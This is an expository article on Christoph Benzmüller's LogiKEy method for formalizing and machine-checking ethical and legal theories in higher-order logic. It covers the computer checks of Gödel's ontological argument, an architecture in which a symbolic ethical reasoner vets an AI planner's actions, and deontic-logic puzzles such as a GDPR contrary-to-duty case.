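# Christoph Benzmüller's LogiKEy framework for explicit ethical and legal reasoning in machines

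## Who Benzmüller is and why he wants machines to reason explicitly about ethics

Christoph Benzmüller (born 1968) is a German computer scientist who holds the chair for AI Systems Engineering at the University of Bamberg and is also a professor at Freie Universität Berlin (FU Berlin). He works on automated reasoning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs draw conclusions from statements written in a formal logic. He argues that autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, should check their planned actions against ethical and legal theories written in such a logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for designing these theories and testing them by computer. The name comes from "logic and knowledge engineering". The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in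 2020.

A normative theory here is a set of statements, taken from ethics or law, about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Deontic logic is the logic of those three notions. Logicians typically write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", and then define *p* as forbidden if not-*p* is obligatory and as permitted if not-*p* is not obligatory.

### From theorem provers to Gödel's God

Benzmüller received his doctorate from Saarland University in 1999, with a thesis on higher-order theorem proving. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof that a statement follows from given axioms. Many provers use first-order logic, which can generalise about individuals ("every driver is licensed"). Higher-order logic can also generalise about properties ("whatever property one twin has, the other has too"), which makes it far more expressive but makes proofs much harder to find. Benzmüller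 built the higher-order prover Leo-II with Lawrence Paulson and others, and it won its category in the 2010 world championship for theorem provers. He later built its successor, Leo-III, with Alexander Steen. He became a professor at FU Berlin in 2021 and moved to the Bamberg chair in February 2022.

Benzmüller also uses proof assistants and model finders. In a proof assistant, a person writes a proof and the program checks every step. A model finder searches for a situation in which given statements are all true. If it finds one, the statements are consistent, and if it finds a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, the conclusion does not follow. Benzmüller mostly uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which includes a model finder and can also send statements to outside theorem provers to be proved.

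He became known beyond his field for applying these tools to a proof of the existence of God. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recount in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that in spring 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel asked a younger colleague, Dana Scott, to preserve some of his papers. The papers included a sketch of an ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God. Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar without permission, and word of it spread. The argument uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which logicians usually explain in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. A statement is necessary if it is true in every world that counts as possible. Gödel starts from an undefined notion of a "positive" property, defines a God-like being as one that has all positive properties,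 and concludes that such a being necessarily exists.

Benzmüller and the logician Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the argument to Leo-II, and the prover derived a contradiction from Gödel's own axioms. Philosophers had missed it. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the fault to one definition. For Gödel, a property Y is the essence of an individual *x* if Y entails every property of *x*, where "Y entails Z" means that in every possible world whatever has Y also has Z:

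□∀*x* (Y*x* → Z*x*)

This definition of essence doesn't require *x* to have Y. Being different from oneself is a property that nothing can have. Since nothing has it in any world, it is trivially true that whatever has it also has every other property, so this empty property is an essence of everything. Gödel also defines necessary existence as the property a thing has if each of its essences has an instance in every possible world. He counts necessary existence as positive, and his axioms imply that every positive property belongs to something in some possible world. It follows that in some possible world something must be different from itself.

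Scott's version removes the contradiction by adding a clause to the definition, that *x* must have Y. The researchers then verified Scott's argument in two proof assistants. But even in this version the premises imply modal collapse, meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true, which on one reading rules out free will. Jordan Howard Sobel had noticed this by hand, and the provers quickly confirmed it. The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson avoided the collapse by keeping only half of one axiom and redefining essence and God-likeness. Computer checks showed that his argument is also valid, though according to Kirchner and colleagues it has the drawback of allowing several distinct God-like beings.

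Benzmüller returned to this material in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026). He ported all thirty files of the 2025 study with Scott to a second proof assistant, Lean 4, and listed the axioms used in each theorem's proof. He also turned the steps of the argument into a test set for automated provers, with 294 theorems and 45 statements that the earlier study had refuted or left open. Six provers together proved 227 of the theorems within ten seconds each, and none proved any of the 45 other statements.

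### Why ethics looked like the next case

Benzmüller and colleagues cite the approach's good performance in these studies as a core motivation for turning to ethics and law. Like Gödel's theory, a normative theory can start from a fairly short list of principles and definitions, phrased with modal words ("must", "may"), and have consequences that its writers never saw. If two principles contradict each other, then in classical logic everything follows from them, including that every action is both obligatory and forbidden. A consistent theory can also imply something that nobody intended, as Gödel's implies modal collapse. LogiKEy therefore includes a step in which the designer explores what a formalized theory implies and revises it if the results are unwelcome. The paper illustrates this step with the Gödel work.

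Benzmüller and Scott recall Leibniz's hope for a universal formal language in which people could reason about morals much as they do in geometry. They also say that a proof depends on postulates and definitions that may be controversial, and even on the choice of logic. The computer study did not settle whether God exists, and a consistent ethical theory may still be a bad one. Ethics is also harder to formalize than Gödel's notes, which were already written in formulas, because somebody has to translate the prose of statutes and moral philosophy into logic.

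### How the ethical reasoner works

A written normative theory can be tested at a desk or built into a machine. For the second use, Benzmüller and colleagues sketch an architecture with two main parts. An AI planner works out what the system should do, and an ethical reasoner checks the planner's proposals against the theory before the system carries them out.

One of their examples is a smart home, which processes personal data around the clock and so falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Suppose the planner proposes sending a camera recording to an insurance company. Before sending it, the system passes the proposal to the ethical reasoner, together with pointers to the relevant data (who appears in the recording, what they have agreed to) and the normative theory, here a formal version of the data protection rules. The reasoner determines whether the action is acceptable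 and explains its verdict. It might reject the transfer because the recording shows a visitor who has not consented and no other legal ground applies. The system executes only proposals that pass this check.

LogiKEy's tools can check an action by searching for a proof that the facts and the theory together forbid it. If the prover finds one, the proof also serves as the explanation, because it shows which rule and which facts led to the verdict. Failure to find a proof does not show that the action is allowed. A model finder can help by producing a situation in which all the facts and rules hold and the action is not forbidden. Someone must still decide what the machine does when neither tool produces a result in time, and the paper deliberately leaves out the details of the architecture.

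The planner may be a neural network, a system of symbolic rules or a mixture, since the reasoner assesses the proposed action and not the computation behind it. Ideally, Benzmüller and his co-authors write, the planner already has solid ethical competence of its own, and the reasoner adds a layer of control and explanation. They also limit the check to the actions considered most critical, which matters in practice because proof search takes time.

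### The case for machines that give reasons

*Reasonable Machines* (2020), a short manifesto by Benzmüller and Bertram Lomfeld, a legal scholar at FU Berlin, gives the fullest case for building machines that reason explicitly about ethics. It starts from the premise that autonomous systems will inevitably decide moral and legal questions, and its examples are self-driving cars, weapons, hospital triage, predictive policing and credit scoring. A car that has to choose between braking hard and swerving settles such a question whether or not its makers thought about it.

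Benzmüller's next premise is that the decision process in most modern AI systems is hidden, in the sense that a neural network's millions of numerical parameters do not translate into reasons a person could examine. This makes it hard to hold anyone accountable or to intervene.

The third premise is that transparency, the usual political demand, is not enough. Benzmüller and Lomfeld grant that research into the inner workings of neural networks is relevant, but such networks suffer from biased training data and from adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make them fail), and explaining a fault does not remove it. Engineers then have to repair the system offline in several stages, which is even harder if the system keeps learning while in use. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2021) argue in *Value-Oriented Ethico-Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* that explanations given after the event are hardly suited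 to preventing disasters and could even invite attacks.

The last premise is an analogy between machines and people. Much of moral psychology holds that human action begins with quick intuition and that reasons come afterwards. Societies still function because they ask people to justify their actions by shared moral or legal standards, and others can challenge the justification. On this view, a machine's opaque computation corresponds to intuition, but the machine lacks the capacity to give reasons and receive them from others. Benzmüller and Lomfeld conclude that engineers should add this capacity through "ethico-legal governors", which search a theory laid down by regulating bodies for a justification of each intended action.

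The manifesto accepts after-the-fact reasons and the 2021 abstract criticizes after-the-fact explanations, but the two positions are compatible. The governor produces its reasons after the planner chooses an action but before the machine carries it out, so they can still stop the action.

If transparency cannot prevent harm, machines need some check before they act, but that check need not be a logical theory. Benzmüller and Lomfeld also allow another neural network to produce the reasons. They accept that this network would be opaque too, but consider that less of a problem as long as its reasons consistently comply with the prescribed standards. This is a large concession, because a network trained to produce acceptable reasons may produce them for unacceptable actions, and someone would have to check each one. The case for explicit logic rests mainly on formal proofs, because anyone with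 a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the stated rules and facts.

A language model that can discuss ethics may still need a separate reasoner. At a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, the logician Jan Broersen argued that models like ChatGPT can answer ethical questions but do not base their own behaviour on that knowledge, and that the guardrails of the time did little to close the gap. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, documents his argument. If he was right, a model that answers ethical questions well may still behave badly. His claim concerned the systems of early 2023, and applying it to current ones would require new evidence.

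Benzmüller has maintained this position in more recent work. In the German book chapter *Symbolische Kontrolle für subsymbolische Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("Symbolic control for subsymbolic artificial intelligence?", 2025), he writes that strong AI is, in his view, not immediately in sight, but that safe AI deserves the greatest attention regardless. He worries about the unreflective use of powerful but imperfect systems in very critical areas, including the military. His argument does not depend on that forecast, because a more capable planner would have more critical actions to propose and the check would matter at least as much. In the same year, Benzmüller and Scott remarked that proposals to control neural systems by symbolic methods are not new but now receive more attention.

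### What the critics say

A reasoner of this kind works from a description of the world, and if the description is wrong, even a valid proof can lead to a wrong verdict. In the smart home, the reasoner would approve a camera system's transfer if the system mistook a visitor for the owner. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar, which included Agata Ciabattoni, Louise Dennis and Guido Governatori, raised a closely related difficulty. In the report by Ciabattoni and colleagues, the group notes that symbolic methods can require a lot of computation and are less suited to sensor data and to environments governed by chance. The group found machine learning better in these respects but lacking in transparency and modularity, and was unsure how learning from rewards and penalties could handle a complex body of norms. They recommended combining the two approaches.

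Benzmüller's architecture is already such a combination, and it partly addresses the problem. The reasoner has access to the application data as well as the planner's proposal, so it need not rely on the planner for everything. This does not help if both draw on the same faulty camera. Other work tackles the translation step directly. At the same seminar, Ken Satoh described a system that uses a neural language model to extract the legally relevant facts from a case description, then passes them to hand-written legal rules. The neural part can still err, but a person can at least read the extracted facts and correct them.

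Descriptions can also fail because the rules are vague. Dennis, who has helped to formalize the UK Highway Code, pointed to rules such as "be considerate to other road users", which no sensor can check. Benzmüller and colleagues concede that LogiKEy does not eliminate this problem. It does let legal and ethical experts try out different precise readings of a vague term and see what each would imply. This helps while people are designing the theory, but much less when a car has half a second to decide.

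Another objection is that the reasoner's justification may have nothing to do with why the planner chose the action. The Dagstuhl participants distinguished an explanation, which describes how a system reached its decision, from a justification, which is an argument that the decision is acceptable. Benzmüller and Lomfeld reply that a court reviewing an official's decision can ignore the official's private motive if the act and the reasons given for it meet the legal standard, and that machines should be treated the same way. At the seminar, the legal theorist Antonino Rotolo lent this view some support by observing that legal theory has very often treated justification as the central notion.

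The reply is a good one when the question is whether an action may go ahead, but it fails where the actual reason is part of what makes the action wrong. Suppose a bank's network rejects applicants because of a pattern that tracks their ethnicity, while the ethical reasoner finds a lawful ground for each refusal, such as low income. Every verdict would look compliant, but the bank would still be discriminating. The Dagstuhl group likewise named the detection of bias as the task for which explanation matters. So the reasoner cannot replace research into what happens inside the planner, and Benzmüller and Lomfeld call their approach complementary to such research.

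A group that included Kevin Baum, Virginia Dignum, Bertram Malle and Marija Slavkovik made the broadest criticism of top-down machine ethics at the seminar. They described a company whose machine violates a norm. The company adds a constraint that makes this violation impossible, but in some new situation the constrained machine violates another norm. After enough rounds, the machine's behaviour is neither desirable nor predictable. This criticism applies less to LogiKEy than to approaches that treat ethics as a growing list of prohibitions, because LogiKEy is meant to provide theories that a designer can test as a whole and logics that still give sensible guidance after a violation. Xavier Parent, a co-author of LogiKEy, was also in the group.

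Ilaria Canavotto, John Horty and Eric Pacuit propose building up a machine's norms case by case, instead of writing the whole theory in advance. Judges do the same in the common law, where each decision constrains later ones. Their example is a robot childminder. This approach suits areas where people agree more readily about cases than about principles. The resulting norms are still explicit and a machine could reason with them, so the three disagree with Benzmüller mostly about where the theory should come from.

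## How LogiKEy expresses many logics within one

Anyone formalizing a normative theory first has to choose a logic, and deontic logicians disagree about which is best. Most of the candidates have no dedicated theorem prover, because building one takes specialists a long time. Benzmüller avoids this work by defining each logic inside higher-order logic (HOL), which already has good provers and model finders. HOL is the meta-logic, and each logic defined in it is an object logic.

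### Higher-order logic in brief

LogiKEy uses a version of HOL that the logician Alonzo Church published in 1940. Every expression has a type. Type *o* contains the two truth values, type *i* contains individuals, and α → β is the type of functions that take something of type α and return something of type β. The property of being red has type *i* → *o*, since it returns true or false for each individual.

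HOL also has a notation for functions without names. The expression λ*x*.*s* stands for the function that takes *x* and returns *s*. So λ*x*.(*x* is red ∧ *x* is round) is the property of being red and round. Applying it to a ball *b* gives the statement "*b* is red ∧ *b* is round". Replacing a variable with an argument in this way is the only computation the examples below need.

Types prevent paradoxes such as Russell's, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. In HOL, a set is a function that returns true for its members. A function of type α → *o* accepts only arguments of type α, so it cannot take itself as an argument, which makes Russell's set impossible to define.

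### A modal logic in a few definitions

In modal logic, whether a formula is true depends on the possible world. A shallow embedding takes this literally and treats the formula as a function from worlds to truth values. Let type *i* now contain worlds. A formula φ then has type *i* → *o*, and φ*w* means that φ is true at world *w*. A relation *R* records which worlds count as possible from which, so *Rwv* means that *v* is accessible from *w*. The designer defines the modal connectives on the left by HOL expressions on the right:

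φ ∧ ψ := λ*w*.(φ*w* ∧ ψ*w*)

□φ := λ*w*.∀*v*.(*Rwv* → φ*v*)

◇φ := λ*w*.∃*v*.(*Rwv* ∧ φ*v*)

The last line defines "possibly φ" as true at *w* if φ is true at some world accessible from *w*. A formula is valid if it is true at every world, which in HOL is ∀*w*.φ*w*. These definitions and a similar line for negation fully define the basic modal logic K, as Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) explain in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*. A prover can then derive the textbook axioms and rules for K as theorems.

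Take the formula □(φ ∧ ψ), "necessarily, φ and ψ". To ask whether it is valid is to ask whether this holds:

∀*w*.(□(φ ∧ ψ))*w*

Replacing □ by its definition gives

∀*w*.∀*v*.(*Rwv* → (φ ∧ ψ)*v*)

and replacing the modal "and" by its definition gives

∀*w*.∀*v*.(*Rwv* → (φ*v* ∧ ψ*v*)).

After these replacements, the formula contains no modal symbols, so any prover for higher-order logic (HOL) can work on it. Isabelle/HOL makes the replacements in the background, and the user sees only the modal formula.

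Adding the quantifiers "all" and "some" to a logic normally requires new machinery for handling variables, but HOL already handles variables through λ. The modal "everything is Φ" therefore needs only one more definition, λ*w*.∀*x*.(Φ*xw*), which is true at *w* if every *x* is Φ at *w*. The formula ◇∀*x*.P*x* then unfolds at *w* to ∃*v*.(*Rwv* ∧ ∀*x*.P*xv*), meaning that at some accessible world everything has property P. The same definition works whether *x* ranges over individuals, properties or functions. Benzmüller writes in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) that no practical prover for higher-order modal logic existed before this technique.

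Ordinary language leaves open whether "everything" covers all possible individuals or only those that exist at *w*, so the designer has to choose. Adding the condition "*x* exists at *w*" to the definition gives the narrower reading. In the study of Gödel's argument, some results depended on this choice.

One further line yields standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest logic of obligation. Read □ as "it is obligatory that", write it O, and take the accessible worlds to be the ideal ones. Then require that every world has at least one accessible world:

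∀*w*.∃*v*.*Rwv*

A prover can derive ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*) from this requirement, which rules out conflicting obligations. The requirement guarantees that some world *v* is accessible from *w*. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true at *w*, *p* would have to be both true and false at *v*. Without the requirement, a world might have no ideal alternatives. Everything would then be obligatory at that world, because "*p* is true at all ideal worlds" holds trivially when there are none.

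### Why each embedding needs a proof

A small mistake in these definitions can produce a different logic. If a designer wrote ∧ instead of → in the definition of □, "necessarily φ" would require every world to be accessible from *w*. The provers would still produce correct proofs, but about the wrong logic.

Each embedding therefore needs a proof that it is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the object logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. In the 2020 LogiKEy paper, Benzmüller and colleagues treat this proof as the main test of success for an embedded logic. Their example is a deontic logic called system E, where the proof matches models of the logic with models of HOL in which the same formulas are true. They also recommend testing each embedding on benchmark problems, because a proof on paper does not show that the code is free of bugs.

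### Using deep and shallow embeddings together

These proofs had to be on paper because a shallow embedding keeps only the truth conditions of the object logic's formulas, not the formulas themselves. For example, *p* ∧ *q* and *q* ∧ *p* become the same function. Without the original formulas, nobody can state inside HOL that the translation matches them.

A deep embedding represents each formula as a tree of symbols, stored as data, and a separate function computes from the tree when the formula is true. Because the tree keeps the formula's original structure, a designer can prove things about formulas themselves, such as what happens when one variable replaces another. But these proofs usually use induction on the structure of formulas, which automated provers handle poorly, and the extra layer slows down everyday reasoning in the logic.

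*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) presents deep and shallow embeddings of propositional modal logic, which has no quantifiers. A function translates each deep formula into its shallow counterpart, and Isabelle/HOL proves almost automatically that the two are true in the same circumstances. The proof first covers the simplest formulas, then shows that the match holds for a whole formula if it holds for its parts.

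The study included two shallow versions. In the heavy version, every formula carries the set of worlds, the accessibility relation and the truth values of the basic statements, while in the light version it carries only the current world, as in the definitions above. Of 38 valid test statements, the automated tools proved 36 with the light version, 34 with the heavy one and 33 with the deep embedding. Benzmüller does not consider these numbers conclusive, since the logic and most of the tests are simple, but the results fit the expectation that lighter formulas are easier to prove.

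In July 2026, *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) extended the method to first-order modal logic, in the version where the same individuals exist at every world. The light embedding fixes in advance which individual each variable stands for. The variables can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, but a model may contain more individuals than any such list can cover, for example one for each real number. Some individuals would then have no variable, and the match between the embeddings would not extend to them. Benzmüller and Kirchner therefore used Isabelle/HOL to verify a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which shows that every model of this logic contains a part that is small enough for such a list and in which the same formulas are true. The variables can cover that part, which is enough to prove the embedding faithful.

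The 2025 result holds for each model separately, so it carries over to SDL, whose models are those in which every world has at least one accessible world. Most of the other deontic logics in LogiKEy still rely on proofs on paper. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) name higher-order modal logic as a high priority for the same treatment, with the rest of LogiKEy's logics to follow.

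### The layers and the workflow

LogiKEy has four layers. HOL is the base, object logics come next, normative theories use those logics, and applications use the theories.

To add an object logic, the designer picks a precise semantics for it and writes the embedding. A model finder checks that the definitions are consistent, and provers check that the logic's textbook axioms follow from them. The designer then proves that the embedding is faithful, searches for unwanted theorems and runs the benchmark tests.

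A designer starts work on a normative theory by analyzing its source, which may be a philosopher's book or a statute such as the German road traffic act, which Benzmüller and colleagues began to formalize with students. The designer decides how fine-grained the formulas must be. "The driver yields to the pedestrian" could be a single unit, or the theory could distinguish drivers, pedestrians and the act of yielding. The designer also lists the theory's basic notions, quantifiers and modal words, including any that concern time or necessity, because these determine which logics are suitable. The designer then writes the formulas, regularly checking that they are consistent and that the provers still respond quickly.

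For an application, engineers choose an architecture for the ethical reasoner and load the theory into it. They test offline whether it recognises forbidden actions fast enough, and then test the whole system in practice.

When a layer fails, the designer can go back and change a lower one, even the logic. In most other systems the logic is fixed, so a designer who meets a contradiction can only change the rules. In the 2020 paper's data protection example, a plausible set of rules and facts was contradictory when formalized in SDL. The researchers kept the rules but restated them in system E, where the basic statement is conditional ("*p* ought to be the case, given *q*"). The contradiction disappeared, because the fault was in the logic and the rules did not need repair.

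### Undecidability

A logic is decidable if some program can determine in finite time whether any given formula is valid. Propositional modal logic is decidable, but HOL is not, so a prover may search forever for a proof that does not exist. Researchers in knowledge representation, who tend to prefer specialised and efficient formalisms, have therefore been sceptical about using HOL for ethical reasoning.

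Benzmüller and colleagues reply that HOL has decidable parts, and that a decidable problem can stay decidable after translation. For example, the translation of □(φ ∧ ψ) above belongs to the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic in which conditions like *Rwv* restrict what the quantifiers range over. Isabelle/HOL and the prover Leo-III pass such problems to specialised solvers. A designer risks an endless search only with a more expressive theory, which a decidable logic could not have stated anyway.

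A more expressive logic can also shorten proofs. Benzmüller and colleagues teach this with an inference devised by the philosopher George Boolos, which has a short proof in higher-order logic but no first-order proof short enough to write down.

The case studies have run quickly so far. In the data protection example, a prover found the contradiction in SDL within a few milliseconds, and most of the 2025 tests took less than a second on a laptop. But these are small problems, and a complete statute would be a much harder test.

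One attempt did fail. In a master's thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Meder embedded a temporal version of STIT ("seeing to it that"), a logic of agency. It distinguishes what an agent brings about from what merely happens, so it is an obvious candidate for reasoning about responsibility. The embedding worked, but Isabelle/HOL's model finders produced nothing because they search only finite models and this logic has only infinite ones. Without a working model finder, a designer cannot confirm that a theory is consistent. This problem is separate from undecidability, because a search through finite models will never find an infinite one even if the logic is decidable. In 2025 Benzmüller still listed tools for finding infinite models as an important challenge.

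### Leibniz's hope, one level up

Benzmüller presents this work as a way to realise, at least in part, the hope of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) for a universal formal language. Leibniz also wanted a mechanical way to test whether its sentences are true. Two philosophers who disagreed would then sit down at an abacus and say "Let us calculate."

Benzmüller observes that logic has developed in the opposite direction, into a growing "zoo" of logics. Intuitionistic logic, for example, drops the principle that every statement is either true or false, and paraconsistent logics do not allow everything to follow from a contradiction. He therefore looks for universality in the meta-logic, using HOL as a common language for defining and comparing the others, and calls this universal meta-logical reasoning. In *Universal (Meta-)Logical Reasoning* (2018), he argues that HOL is a suitable foundation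 for the kind of reasoning engine Leibniz had in mind. The 2017 paper proposes extending Leibniz's proposal to disputes between people and intelligent machines, who would communicate through rational arguments.

With many logics available, calculation can settle a dispute only if both sides first agree on a logic and on premises. Suppose that Anna has promised one friend to attend a party and another friend to stay away. One philosopher says that she has two conflicting obligations, and another says that this is impossible. The first philosopher's description is contradictory in standard deontic logic but consistent in a logic that allows conflicts between duties. A computer can verify both results, but the philosophers will still disagree, because choosing between these logics means deciding whether obligations can conflict. They may also disagree about a premise, such as whether a careless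 promise creates an obligation.

People who favor different logics can still use the tools to find where they disagree, by running the same example in both logics and comparing the results. Benzmüller and others did something similar for a dispute between Anderson and the logician Petr Hájek about variants of Gödel's argument, and he reports that the provers helped to clarify it. For an ethical reasoner, somebody has to choose the logic in advance. That choice may change which actions the reasoner permits, so it is partly ethical and should not be left to engineers alone.

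### One rich foundation or many logics?

In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, a preprint from May 2026, Benzmüller and colleagues defend this plurality against "logical imperialism", their term for building large libraries of formal proofs on one foundation that nobody questions. Their example is division by zero. Some libraries stipulate that 1/0 = 0, which makes it a theorem that something equals 1/0. Benzmüller and colleagues grant that the convention is useful, because a prover no longer has to check for zero at each step, and that large projects have to commit to some foundation. But they worry that later users, including AI systems, will mistake such conventions for neutral mathematics.

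The philosopher Edward Zalta offers the most serious alternative. His *Principia Logico-Metaphysica* is meant as a single foundation for metaphysics, mathematics and the sciences. It distinguishes two ways of having a property. An ordinary detective exemplifies being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, an abstract object, only encodes it. This distinction lets Zalta reconstruct numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters in one system. If one foundation can accommodate all of this, there seems to be little reason to leave the choice of logic open.

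Benzmüller and colleagues reply that anyone who uses this rich system must also accept its two kinds of predication and its view that properties can differ even if they necessarily apply to the same things. A researcher who rejects these assumptions has to work against the system. They add that Zalta proposes a foundation, while LogiKEy is a method that researchers can apply to any foundation, including Zalta's.

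Daniel Kirchner embedded Zalta's theory in HOL. Benzmüller recounts in *Recent Successes with a Meta-Logical Approach to Universal Logical Reasoning* that Kirchner, with Isabelle's help, discovered that a known paradox had returned unnoticed. It arose from combining the theory's complex terms with its principle about which relations exist. Kirchner then helped Zalta repair the theory. The episode supports computer checking more directly than it supports pluralism, since a proof assistant built for Zalta's theory might also have exposed the paradox. But nobody has built one, and Kirchner's embedding remains the only way to check work in the theory by computer.

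Philosophers can also object that LogiKEy is still monist, despite supporting many logics, because it interprets every object logic in classical HOL. In the teaching chapter, Benzmüller and colleagues answer that they chose HOL for its expressiveness and its tools, and that another meta-logic could replace it. This is a fair defense of the method, but the existing results depend on classical reasoning. A strict intuitionist can find intuitionistic logic among the embeddings and still distrust the classical proofs about it. The objection is weaker for ethics and law, since disputes about promises or data protection rarely depend on whether every statement is true or false.

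## Reasoning about duties that have been violated

Contrary-to-duty obligations apply when someone has violated another obligation. Laws contain many of them, such as the duty to pay damages after breaking a contract. An ethical reasoner needs a logic that handles them correctly, because a machine that has broken a rule still has to decide what to do next.

### A contradiction in standard deontic logic

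The data protection example that Benzmüller and colleagues tested in the LogiKEy paper consists of four statements:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent.
2. A company that has processed data unlawfully must erase it.
3. A company must keep lawfully processed data.
4. A company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The first two norms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the third from elsewhere, such as a contract with the customer. Most readers would find the four statements consistent. The company should have processed the data lawfully, but it did not, so now it must erase the data.

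In standard deontic logic (SDL), the statements about Peter's data become:

1. O(lawful)
2. ¬lawful → O(erase)
3. O(lawful → ¬erase)
4. ¬lawful

Lines 2 and 4 imply O(erase), so the company erases the data in every ideal world. By line 1, processing is lawful in every ideal world, and by line 3, the company does not erase the data in any ideal world where processing is lawful. This implies O(¬erase). SDL requires at least one ideal world, and in that world the company would both erase the data and not erase it.

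The computer runs confirmed the problem. The model finder found no situation in which all the statements are true, and provers derived a contradiction. They also derived that the company must erase the data and that it must keep the data. Because contradictory premises imply everything, they also derived an obligation to kill Mary, another person named in the test file.

The condition is outside the O in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Writing both the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of the norms redundant. If line 3 becomes lawful → O(¬erase), it follows from line 4, because its condition is false. If line 2 becomes O(¬lawful → erase), it follows from line 1, because its condition is never true in an ideal world. Neither version matches ordinary language, in which none of the four statements follows from the others. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the first puzzle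 of this kind in 1963.

### Ranking worlds from better to worse

SDL divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it cannot express that one response to a violation is better than another. System E, a dyadic deontic logic by the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist, ranks them instead. *Rwv* now means that world *w* is at least as good as world *v*. The basic statement O(*p*/*q*), "*p* is obligatory, given *q*", is true when *p* holds in all the best *q*-worlds. A best *q*-world is a *q*-world that is at least as good as every *q*-world. In higher-order logic (HOL), the definition is:

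O(ψ/φ) := λ*x*.∀*w*.((φ*w* ∧ ∀*y*.(φ*y* → *Rwy*)) → ψ*w*)

The part before the last arrow picks out the best φ-worlds, and the part after it requires ψ to be true in each of them. In *Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent proved that this embedding is faithful for any kind of ranking.

The three norms are now O(lawful/⊤), O(erase/¬lawful) and O(¬erase/lawful), where ⊤ is always true, so the first norm is unconditional. The original formulas also include the condition that the GDPR protects the data. In the LogiKEy paper, Benzmüller and colleagues repeated their queries with these versions. The model finder found a model, the provers ran out of time without deriving a contradiction, and the model finder produced a situation in which nobody has to kill Mary.

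Finding a model is weaker evidence than it seems. When Benzmüller and colleagues tested Chisholm's puzzle in system E, the model finder returned a single world that was not even as good as itself. That model has no best world, so every obligation in it is trivially true, including any obligation to kill Mary. A model with two worlds shows that the data protection norms can also hold for the right reasons:

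- In the better world, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it.
- In the worse world, which is the actual one, the company processes the data unlawfully and erases it.

The best world overall has lawful processing, so the first norm holds. The only world with unlawful processing has erasure, so the second holds. The only world with lawful processing has no erasure, so the third holds.

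But O(erase/⊤) is false in this model and O(¬erase/⊤) is true, because the company keeps the data in the best world overall. A reasoner that used only unconditional obligations would therefore conclude that the company must keep Peter's data. It has to use the obligation that applies given the situation, O(erase/¬lawful), which correctly requires the company to erase the data.

This is a general feature of system E. Under the axioms listed in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023), O(*p*/⊤) cannot be derived from O(*p*/*q*) and *q* unless *q* is settled, meaning true in every world of the model. Treating the violation as settled would not help here, because the model would then contain no lawful worlds. The duty to process data lawfully could then be true only if there were no best world, in which case everything would be obligatory.

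The reasoner must also decide how much of the situation to include. O(erase/¬lawful) does not imply that the company must erase the data if a court has also ordered it to preserve the data as evidence. This leaves room for exceptions, but an irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week, could also block the conclusion. Requiring the ranking to be transitive limits the problem. This means that if *w* is at least as good as *v*, and *v* is at least as good as *u*, then *w* must be at least as good as *u*. A prover confirmed that an obligation then still holds when any fact that is not forbidden in the situation is added.

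### Testing the ranking on a problem in population ethics

Parent and Benzmüller studied more generally how the properties of the ranking affect the logic. For instance, if every possible condition has a best world, then O(*p*/*q*) and O(¬*p*/*q*) cannot both be true when *q* is possible. Without this assumption both can be true, and then everything is obligatory given *q*. The philosopher David Lewis rejected the assumption because worlds might get better without end. On his definition, O(*p*/*q*) is true if there are no *q*-worlds, or if *p* holds in some *q*-world and in every *q*-world at least as good as that one. The model finder confirmed that a conflict of duties does not make everything obligatory under this definition.

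The tools dealt with 82 such problems in under two minutes on a computer with 8 GB of memory. They verified the links in only one direction, showing that a property of the ranking is enough to make an axiom valid. In the other direction, the model finder produced rankings that satisfy the axiom but lack the property.

Parent and Benzmüller then applied the system to a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In population A, everyone has a very good life. Population A+ contains the same number of equally happy people, plus others whose lives are less good but still worth living. Population B is as large as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below that in A. Three judgments seem plausible:

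- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is better than A+, since it has more welfare and more equality.

If betterness is transitive, the last two judgments imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the first. Accepting that B is better and repeating the argument leads to Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Larry Temkin and others have responded by rejecting transitivity.

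Parent and Benzmüller translated "A+ is at least as good as A" as "A+ is permitted, given A+ or A". The provers confirmed that the three judgments contradict each other if the ranking of worlds is transitive, and the model finder showed that they are consistent if the ranking has no special properties. They are also consistent under a requirement weaker than transitivity, that worlds never form a circle in which each is strictly better than the next. For example, A can be strictly better than B, B strictly better than A+, and A+ exactly as good as A. This ranking meets the weaker requirement, and A is still the best of the three. But it makes A+ as good as A even though A+ is worse than B and B is worse than A, which is hard to accept. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to judge whether this makes the repugnant conclusion less persuasive.

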